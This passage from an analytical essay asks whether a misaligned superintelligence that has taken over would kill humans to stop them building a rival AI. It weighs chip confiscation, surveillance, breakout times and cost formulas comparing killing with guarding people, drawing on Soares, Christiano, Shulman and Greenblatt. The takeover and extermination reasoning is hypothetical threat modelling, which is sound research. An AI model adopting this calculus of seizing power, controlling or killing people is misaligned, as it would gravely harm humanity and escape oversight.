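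The uncertainty about *C* is a more serious difficulty. The 25 kg figure for a bomb is a convention, and a skilled designer might manage with less, but the figure is uncertain only by a factor of several. For a rival AI, 10²³ FLOP and 10²⁷ FLOP are both defensible guesses. Sixteen H100s would need half a year for the first and 5,000 years for the second. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also lists, among the limits of comparing AI with nuclear weapons, that thresholds are hard to observe. Sensors around the world can detect the shaking from an underground nuclear test, but a training run that crosses a dangerous level of ability looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

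Chips also have far more civilian uses than enriched uranium, which mostly fuels reactors. Inspectors can watch the enrichment plants and leave everyone who uses the electricity alone, but a forbidden training run can use the same chips in the same building as weather forecasts or drug research, so inspectors have to check what the chips are calculating. Human governments would find that expensive and intrusive, but an indifferent incumbent AI could ban every use.

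### Breakout time against detection time

A long breakout time protects the incumbent AI only if it notices the project and stops it before the end:

detection time + response time < breakout time.

The Iran deal's target of a one-year breakout time was meant to give other governments enough time to detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, aims to detect the diversion of bomb-ready material within about a month. If Iran started from natural uranium, governments would have about a year to respond after detection. If it started from uranium enriched to 60%, it could produce enough bomb-grade material between two monthly inspections.

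Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. An older system focused on the sites that countries declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, though every weapons programme it missed came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. The older system's record is more relevant to survivors, because they wouldn't declare anything.

The time available for detection can also change during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have both stopped improving their AI, with one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated. But both countries keep adding chips, so it would need only 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two years. An inspection system that took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year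 later. The scenario is hypothetical and assumes that compute doubles every six months. If an incumbent AI had closed the chip factories, compute would shrink instead, and the time available would grow unless better methods more than made up for the lost chips.

Gan assumes that inspectors are equally likely to find a violation in any month. If they make *m* discoveries a month on average and the breakout takes *w* months, the chance that they miss it is

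e^(−*mw*).

In his example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter a government, because it would lose more from being caught than it could expect to gain. But 68% of attempts would still succeed, which would be too many for an incumbent AI that could lose everything, particularly if the survivors had little reason to fear punishment. To reduce the chance of failing to catch a project in time to one in a million, the average detection time would have to be about a fourteenth of the breakout time. That is seven or eight weeks for a two-year project and about two days for a one-month project.

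The formula is too optimistic about projects that the incumbent AI can't see, because watching for longer doesn't reveal them. A society that uses computer networks might need only weeks of training, but it would find the project hard to hide. An isolated group with sixteen H100s might need decades, but its servers would draw about 22 kilowatts, no more than a small workshop, and needn't connect to any network. If a single gaming card were enough, the project would be even harder to notice.

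## When a rebuilt AI would threaten an established superintelligence

The formula for AI breakout time includes *C*, the compute needed to train the rival AI. *C* depends on what the rival must be able to do. The rival could compete with the incumbent AI by equalling it, by winning a share of its resources or by seriously damaging it, and each requires a different minimum amount of compute.

### Three meanings of "competitive"

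Equalling the incumbent AI is the hardest. The minimum also rises over time, because the incumbent goes on improving and adding machines.

A rival could win a share of resources, such as a region with its power stations, without being as strong as the incumbent. It would only have to ensure that the incumbent would lose more by retaking them than they are worth, which is how small countries survive beside large ones. The minimum strength needed for this also rises as the incumbent gets better at fighting.

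Serious damage might require much less. A rival could wreck power stations or corrupt the software that the incumbent AI runs on. If that takes only a fixed level of ability, the minimum compute needed falls as people find better training methods. A rival that could do such damage might also gain resources by threatening to do it.

How much the damage matters depends on whether the incumbent AI could recover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a blog post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimates that slowing industrial growth to keep people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. By the same estimate, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An incumbent set back a few weeks by an attack would therefore lose almost nothing, unless it was unusually impatient or someone else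 could take power in those weeks.

### Why a late start looks hopeless

Sixteen H100s are about one part in 1.25 million of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If the incumbent AI had all the others, it could do a year of the group's computation in 25 seconds. Better methods wouldn't help the group catch up, because the incumbent could use them too and would probably find them first.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technology and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, and may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. By that standard, an AI that ruled the world would still lack a decisive strategic advantage if people could later build something that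 would overthrow it.

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argued that the United States could have used them to dominate the world. Another doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled the Soviet Union. The United States didn't try, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

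The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told the same group that a project would gain a decisive advantage only if its abilities rose very quickly, especially if this surprised everyone else. Even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project with a modest fraction of the world's output. An isolated group with sixteen H100s would need a more than million-fold rise to match an incumbent AI that had the rest of the chips.

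Another objection to Bostrom's idea is that a leader will have close followers, who can form a coalition against it. Kokotajlo argued against this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), but admitted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a key part of his argument was flawed. The objection may be right about competing AI companies, but it mostly doesn't apply to survivors, whose AI would be far behind and have no strong allies.

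A simple growth model shows what catching up would take. Let *G*₀ be the incumbent AI's initial advantage in computing power, *a* the number of times its computing power doubles each year, and *b* the same number for the rival. After *t* years the advantage is

*G*(*t*) = *G*₀ × 2^((*a* − *b*)*t*).

The rival catches up only if *b* is greater than *a*, and catching up takes log₂(*G*₀)/(*b* − *a*) years. For an advantage *G*₀ of 1.25 million, this is about 20/(*b* − *a*) years.

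| Incumbent AI's computing power | Rival's computing power | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | doubles every year | 20 years |
| doubles every two years | doubles every year | 40 years |
| doubles every year | doubles every six months | 20 years |
| doubles every year | doubles every year | never |
| stays the same | falls 9% a year as chips fail | never |

Without a chip industry, the last row is the most realistic for an isolated group. The group could grow quickly only by taking chips from someone else, and the incumbent AI would have nearly all of them. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that a project could dominate the world economy by stealing faster than the economy grew. Christiano replied that the project would have to be better at theft than the rest of the world. To steal chips from the incumbent, a rival AI would have to break into computers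 that a stronger AI was guarding.

The rival would also have to remain unnoticed while it grew. After six doublings, the group would have about 1,000 H100s, which would use as much electricity as a thousand American homes. Even if the incumbent AI had added no chips, it would still have nearly 20,000 times as many and could destroy the rival's. Growing faster would therefore not help a rival that the incumbent found early.

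A surprise attack might let the rival win without drawing level. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, model this using only three lengths of time. The lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. The attack time is how long an AI takes to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended opponent, and the defence time is how long it takes to protect itself. If the leader attacks and the follower defends, the leader wins if

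attack time < lag + defence time.

If the follower attacks while the leader prepares a defence, the follower wins only if

lag + attack time < defence time.

If the incumbent AI needs a year to secure itself and the rival needs a month to attack, the rival has to be less than 11 months behind. A competing laboratory might be that close, but a group with sixteen H100s would need 20 years just to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training. In this model, a group that far behind has a chance only if the incumbent never builds a defence or needs decades to do so.

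A lead doesn't always last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies that compete using advanced AI. The follower can catch up if technology spreads easily enough, but the leader can pull further ahead if better AI speeds up AI research or if it reinvests its income in more hardware. In 40–60% of the 4,000 simulations described in a post about the report, which has the same title, the leader's income became 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing.

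These results are only loosely relevant to survivors, because the model assumes that people control their AI and it measures income instead of military power. Still, an isolated group would have no trade or shared technology to help it catch up, while the incumbent AI could keep reinvesting.

### Why a small rival could still matter

The growth model compares the two AIs with each other, but an attack may depend more on what the rival can do in absolute terms. Suppose that training methods improve threefold a year on both sides and the chips keep working. After ten years, sixteen H100s could train what would have taken

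16 × 3¹⁰ ≈ 945,000

Better methods could eventually let the group build an AI as capable as one that 945,000 H100s could have produced in the first year. The incumbent AI would still be 1.25 million times ahead, but the group could then develop any dangerous attack that needed only that level of ability. If methods improved by only 1.3-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest for very small training runs, reaching that level would take 42 years, and the chips would probably fail first.

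Eliezer Yudkowsky once joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He called this Moore's law of mad science, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The joke describes a real possibility, that better technology lets less capable people do things that once took a genius. But no one has measured such a trend, and IQ is a poor measure of the equipment and teamwork that a weapon requires.

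Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), develops a similar idea more carefully. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could ban glass, but pieces would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and somebody would eventually use them. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people greatly strengthen policing or global government. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's people or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

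If a few gaming cards were enough to build a dangerous rival, the incumbent AI would be in a similar position to the governments in Bostrom's thought experiment, whose citizens could make a devastating weapon from materials such as glass. Survivors would have old cards, and some would have a strong motive to use them. Bostrom adds that a weapon could be somewhat harder to make and still pose this problem if a single use did more damage. The incumbent might therefore worry even if only one group in a million could build a rival, provided that rival could destroy it.

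But Bostrom's hypothesis applies only to a world where police and governments have limited power to prevent attacks. An incumbent AI might have far more power than any government. The hypothesis would then give it a reason to control people, but wouldn't show that it had to kill them. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

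The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals and small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has not yet seen a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on a standard lethality index and found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

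A reader of Hanson's post objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. The objection is stronger for AI than for bombs because weights are so easy to copy, but somebody has to build the rival before anyone can steal it.

Historical data on weapons may not be very relevant, because most of the attacks that worry Bostrom would harm people, who have fragile bodies and need food and clean air. A virus that killed billions of people would not infect an AI, though it might stop the workers who run its power stations. The incumbent AI could also keep copies of its weights in many places, so that it would survive the loss of one data centre.

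Attacks might also come to require more ability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that computer attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can use the one the defender missed. With enough spending, the defender can find and fix most flaws. An incumbent AI with a million times the rival's computing power could do this very thoroughly, so sixteen H100s might never be enough to carry out a successful cyberattack, even with better methods. Physical targets such as power lines are harder to protect, but an AI with spare capacity could survive losing some of them.

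### Early and late periods

The threat from a rival AI changes as the incumbent AI builds its own industry. At first, the incumbent is only somewhat stronger than humanity and still depends on data centres and factories that people run. Later, its own machines produce everything it needs, including more machines.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies might defeat humanity by their numbers, but early on, if people realised the danger, people could attack the few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would first need property where they were safe from being shut down, which human allies might help them get.

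A rival AI would be most dangerous in this period because other companies might be only months from building one as strong as the incumbent. Even a modest attack could let people regain control before the incumbent recovered. Christiano similarly writes in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. If humanity dies after a takeover, he thinks the most likely reason is a conflict between powerful AIs, which might take resources from people or develop too fast to protect them.

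Killing everyone is also hardest in the early period, because the AI has fewer weapons and more to lose if it fails. Suppose it has a 90% chance of keeping power if it leaves people alone. If it attacks and succeeds, the chance rises to 99%, but if the attack fails, people shut it down. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than

0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 91%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an AI's fear of failure could protect people even when it had good reason to fear them. Redwood Research adds that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a while.

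In the late period, killing people would be much easier but would gain the AI much less. Christiano calls the military benefit "a rounding error" for a very powerful AI. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. Those figures are guesses too, and they depend on the assumption that humans can't do permanent damage with few resources. If they could, the incumbent AI would still have a motive to kill people in the late period, though probably a weaker one than before it could repair itself.

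Redwood Research also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people to take or keep power. It estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth after a takeover would kill everyone. If growth didn't kill everyone, Redwood estimates a 5% chance that the takeover itself would, including through killings meant to help the AI keep power. The danger from a rival AI is only one possible reason for those killings, so it accounts for only a small part of the extinction risk under these very speculative estimates.

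Soares replied to Christiano that he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, making conflicts over resources short. If he is right, the early period is also short, and people have little time to build a rival. His argument about rivals is stronger if the incumbent AI takes years to gain that advantage, though even a tiny risk of a rival could be reason enough to kill people if doing so took almost no effort.

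An AI with an early motive to kill people wouldn't necessarily have a motive to kill everyone. If an attack killed 99.9% of people and destroyed the large data centres, about 8 million people would be left, and no laboratory would be close to building a rival. Most survivors would be in isolated groups like the one in case (c), which might need decades to train a rival even if they had sixteen H100s. By the time they finished, the incumbent AI would probably have its own industry. It would have reason to hunt down the survivors immediately only if it thought they could build something dangerous much sooner, perhaps on a single gaming card.

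## Whether controlling chips removes the reason to eliminate humans

To prevent a rival, an incumbent AI could take away what people need to build one and let them live. Nate Soares thinks killing them would be easier. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman think a powerful AI could control them while giving up almost nothing.

### What the AI could control

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves |
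|---|---|---|
| Hold the chip factories | new chips | every chip already sold |
| Collect existing chips | training and running large models | gaming cards, and any chips the search misses |
| Watch electricity and networks | large clusters, training over the internet | a few chips on a private generator |
| Watch people | research, and work with stored weights | anyone the AI doesn't know about |

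Chip factories are the easiest to control. Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, probably at only two or three plants. Their draft treaty would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and halt production wherever inspectors couldn't track the chips. An incumbent AI could close the plants once it no longer needed them.

Stored weights are the hardest to control, because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. The AI would have to make the weights useless by removing the chips that run them, or at least stop people from improving them. Scher and colleagues mention one way to prevent improvement, which is to connect chips with cables that are fast enough for inference but too slow for training. These cables would limit training less than they seem to, because the method used to train Covenant-72B cut traffic between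 machines more than 4,000-fold. The treaty would therefore also ban research on decentralised training.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that the AI could destroy all human technology, since eight billion people without technology wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter added that this might be as bad for most people as being killed, because they depend on global supply chains to stay alive. An AI that took only the chips would do far less harm, but it would have to search more carefully.

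### How governments would look for the chips

MIRI's draft treaty comes with a plan for finding the world's AI chips, which gives some idea of how hard the search would be. Governments would start with the largest clusters.

| H100s in the cluster | Deadline for finding it | Time it needs for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days |
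| 100 | day 100 | 4 months |
| 16 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | never | 32 years |

Governments would find each cluster, except the very largest, at about the time it could finish a training run that the treaty bans.

Satellites can detect the buildings, substations and waste heat of a data centre with 10,000 H100s. To find smaller ones, investigators would rely more on sales records, inspections and interviews with the people who install servers and cooling. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, Scher and colleagues expect the most useful methods to be mandatory reporting, offers to buy or house the chips, undercover sales and surveillance of the black market. They list no method as useful for finding a single H100.

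They also explain why tracking new chips isn't enough, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones. The danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't fall as the total rises. Even broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, because somebody might repair them.

An incumbent AI would have some advantages over the governments. Much of the treaty deals with the United States and China suspecting each other of hiding chips, a problem that a single ruler wouldn't have. The AI could also destroy chips that the treaty would preserve for medicine and business. But the methods for controlling small clusters depend on owners reporting their chips and on neighbours or employees informing on those who don't. People might do that for a treaty they believed in, though they would have less reason to do it for an AI that had conquered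 them, unless it paid or threatened them.

The AI might then have to send machines into buildings to look for chips, and its owners' records would not help much in finding second-hand gaming cards. It could search this way with enough robots and time, but it would not have enough of either at first.

### Why the treaty also restricts research

Removing chips prevents a rival AI only while building one takes more chips than the search has missed. Under the treaty's assumptions, one H100 would take 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If research cut the compute needed to reach a given ability to a third each year, after five years the same chip could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about seven weeks. If the compute needed fell only 1.3-fold each year, a rate that may apply to very small training runs, it would still take more than eight years.

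Besides sudden inventions, Scher and colleagues worry about alternatives to deep learning, the training of large neural networks that now dominates the field. Such alternatives would probably need much less compute, so limits on chips wouldn't stop them. Scher and colleagues point out that today's AIs need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, which suggests that better algorithms exist. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that the period in which AI takes enormous computing power "won't last forever."

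The treaty would therefore ban work on more efficient training. It would also ban work on better chips, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. Governments would interview them, keep track of where they worked and protect whistleblowers. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so ending funding and publication might stop much of the work. The treaty paper also cites the secret US programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well to act in a state's interest.

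An incumbent AI could copy most of this. It could offer the world's AI researchers comfortable lives in a place without computers. That would do little to stop an amateur with a new idea and a gaming graphics card. If a human-level AI can run on one of these cards, as Byrnes thinks, the incumbent would have to collect about 100 million of them or monitor everyone who might own one.

### Soares, Christiano and Shulman on guarding people

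In a footnote to his post, Soares says that killing people sounds much easier than building a surveillance system that could detect and stop every attempt to build a competing superintelligence, even as people tried to subvert that system. He asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He doesn't estimate how much effort either would take.

Christiano replied in the comments that the argument needs numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. His figure for the risk from people was below one in a billion, at a cost below a trillionth of the AI's resources.

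With costs that low, Christiano argues, whether people survive depends mainly on whether the AI cares about them even slightly, in either direction. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, avoiding harm to strangers they mostly don't care about, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He considers this the crux and complains that Soares's post doesn't discuss it.

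Shulman replied to the footnote that several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would use few resources compared with the food and energy that keep the human alive. The same machines could also run people's homes and local infrastructure. They would need no special technology, because the AI's society would already use equally secure AIs and robots everywhere else.

A rough calculation supports him, at least for an AI that has left the Earth. Suppose each of eight billion people has a guard that uses 1.4 kilowatts, which is what one H100 draws once the rest of the server and the cooling are included. Together the guards use

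8 × 10⁹ × 1,400 W ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ W.

The sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so an AI that captured all of it would use about 3% of a trillionth of that power for the guards. It could assign 30 guards to each person and still stay within Christiano's figure.

For an AI that has only just taken over, the same guards would use more than three times the world's present electricity supply. There wouldn't be enough chips either, since the stock in mid-2026 was about one H100-equivalent for every 260 people. But the AI wouldn't have to guard everyone. Using one H100 to watch each of 50,000 AI researchers would take less than 0.2% of that stock. Most of the people left unwatched could build a rival AI only if they had a method that needed very little compute.

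Soares didn't answer the point about guards in that exchange. He told Christiano that he hadn't thought much about these questions and that his post was meant to collect basic arguments. He also said repeatedly that the discussion was off-topic because he was explaining what an AI would do if it were utterly indifferent to people. He accepted that an AI might care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but expected it to rebuild them to suit its own taste, which he counts as killing them. Shulman had raised the possibility that humanity would survive with a small share of the universe. Soares thought it unlikely that people would live on, confined to the solar system with a low level of technology forever.

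That last scenario is close to what successful chip control would look like. Soares doubts it because he thinks the AI won't care enough to bother. His footnote makes a different claim, about which option is easier, and on that question Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument for a mature AI. If an AI can build guards that no human can outwit, it has little to fear from "clever antagonists", and if it can't, it will also have trouble protecting the rest of its infrastructure.

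Another commenter thought that a superintelligence would have much more to fear from the next AIs it built than from anything humans could build. Someone else replied that it could face both threats at once. The guards could add to the threat from its own AIs, because each guard would be a capable AI whose loyalty the superintelligence had to be sure of.

### Comparing the costs

Killing people is cheaper than controlling them only if

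*K* < *M* + *qL*,

where, as before, *K* is the full cost of killing, *M* the cost of control, *q* the chance of a rival in spite of it, and *L* the AI's loss if one appears. The table gives each amount as a share of everything the AI could ever own. Christiano supplied *M* and *q* in the first two rows, and the other numbers are invented.

| Assumptions | *M* | *q* | *L* | *M* + *qL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
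| Christiano's figures, a rival could take everything | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 100% | 10⁻⁹ |
| Christiano's figures, a rival could do limited damage | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Leaky control, a rival could do serious damage | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Control mostly fails, a rival could take everything | 0.1% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the first row, the remaining risk accounts for almost all of the total loss, and the guards for only a thousandth of it. An AI in that position would do better to add guards than to kill anyone. Even so, the total never reaches zero. If the AI were completely indifferent to people, had no use for them and could kill them using less than a billionth of its resources, it would still gain by killing them. Chip control therefore leaves Soares's indifferent AI with a reason to kill, but one so weak that almost any preference for keeping people alive would outweigh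 it.

In the third row, the preference would have to be worth a thousandth of everything the AI could own. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on deaths from AI takeover, gives about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared or because someone else would compensate it for doing so. He gives only about a 30% chance of a motive worth more than a thousandth of its resources. If these guesses are roughly right, how well the AI controls chips and research could decide whether people survive in a large share of cases.

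The formula assumes that killing always works. If there is a chance *r* that some people survive the attempt and build a rival, killing is cheaper only if

*K* + *rL* < *M* + *qL*.

A group in a remote valley that the AI never finds would escape both the guards and the killers. If half of the 1% risk in the third row came from groups like that, killing would remove only the other half, and the threshold for *K* would fall from 0.1% to about 0.05%. This weakens Soares's case, because finding everyone is much of the work in either plan. The objection doesn't apply if the AI makes the whole planet uninhabitable, because that requires no search.

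The case for killing humans rather than guarding chips gets stronger over longer periods, because the AI has to kill them only once but the guards have to succeed every year. To keep the total risk of a rival under one in a billion for a thousand years, the average risk per year has to stay below one in a trillion. But *L* should shrink as the AI spreads to places that no rival on Earth could reach.

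People would also resist control of chips. John Clark Levin expects people to fight back against a takeover, so he thinks it would end with either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an AI that began by confiscating chips might start a war, and *M* would have to include the burden of fighting it. But killing people would provoke at least as much resistance, unless the AI could do it before they had time to react.

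### While the AI still needs human industry

*K* is highest while people still run the factories and power stations. AI Impacts describes killing everyone at that stage as suicide for the AI. Its chips would need replacing after perhaps five to seven years, and much of what it takes to make new ones is known only to engineers, who learned it on the job.

A superintelligence might work out how to make chips alone, but AI Impacts replies that it couldn't be sure of its skills without testing them, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. It might instead persuade or force the engineers to work for it, but they are spread over many countries and it would need nearly all of them. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to eliminate people.

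A reader objected that the post isn't written from the viewpoint of an AI determined to solve the problem, and so overlooks obvious ways to reduce it, such as stockpiling or rationing chips and spare parts. The argument about detection also applies only before a takeover. An AI that already held power could practise in the open, with human engineers teaching it.

Still, the AI could expect to lose a lot by killing people early, even if the chance of failure were small. If it had a 10% chance of never restarting its supply chain without people, *K* would be at least 10% of everything it could hope to own. That is a hundred times the threshold in the third row of the table and equal to the threshold in the fourth.

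This dependence limits chip control too. An AI that still needed new chips couldn't close the factories, and would have to keep alive the engineers who could make chips for a rival. It could let the factories run and track every chip that leaves them, as the treaty proposes. People would then be under the closest surveillance when they were most useful to the AI.

Estimates of how long this period would last differ widely. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks a population of AIs able to survive and grow indefinitely without humans could plausibly exist within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thought it might never happen. They disagreed partly about robots and tacit knowledge. Both were talking about AI in general, and an incumbent AI that had taken over the world's factories and could direct all their workers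 might get there sooner.

### Other reasons to kill people

Perfect control of chips would not change the AI's other motives. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that a superintelligence consumes the Earth for its resources. That would kill even people who didn't have a single computer.

Christiano thinks people are more likely to die for other reasons, especially a war between AIs, in which a lead of a few days could decide which one got most of the universe. An AI might also want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be unwilling to wait for people to move out of the way, or just dislike humans.

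Greenblatt's estimates give a rough sense of how much difference chip control could make, though he calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25%. The largest part of that is a 15% chance of extinction from industrial growth. He starts from the 85% chance that the AIs have a small motive to keep people alive, and allows a 15–20% chance that this motive isn't enough, for example because AIs are racing each other. He also gives a 4% chance that extinction happens because the AI actively wants people dead, or wants to change them so much that he counts it as death. It might develop a strange preference about humans because they are so prominent in its training data.

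Fear of a rival is one of the motives covered by the 5% chance of extinction that Greenblatt attributes to the takeover itself. He thinks a very small motive to keep people alive probably wouldn't save many of them during a takeover. If control of chips and research removed that entire 5%, the chance of extinction would fall from about 25% to about 20%. That assumption is too generous, because the AI might also kill people to stop them from fighting or to make its threats believable.

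One reader of Greenblatt's post thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little. On that view, industrial growth would kill everyone after most takeovers, so it would hardly matter whether people could still build a rival AI.
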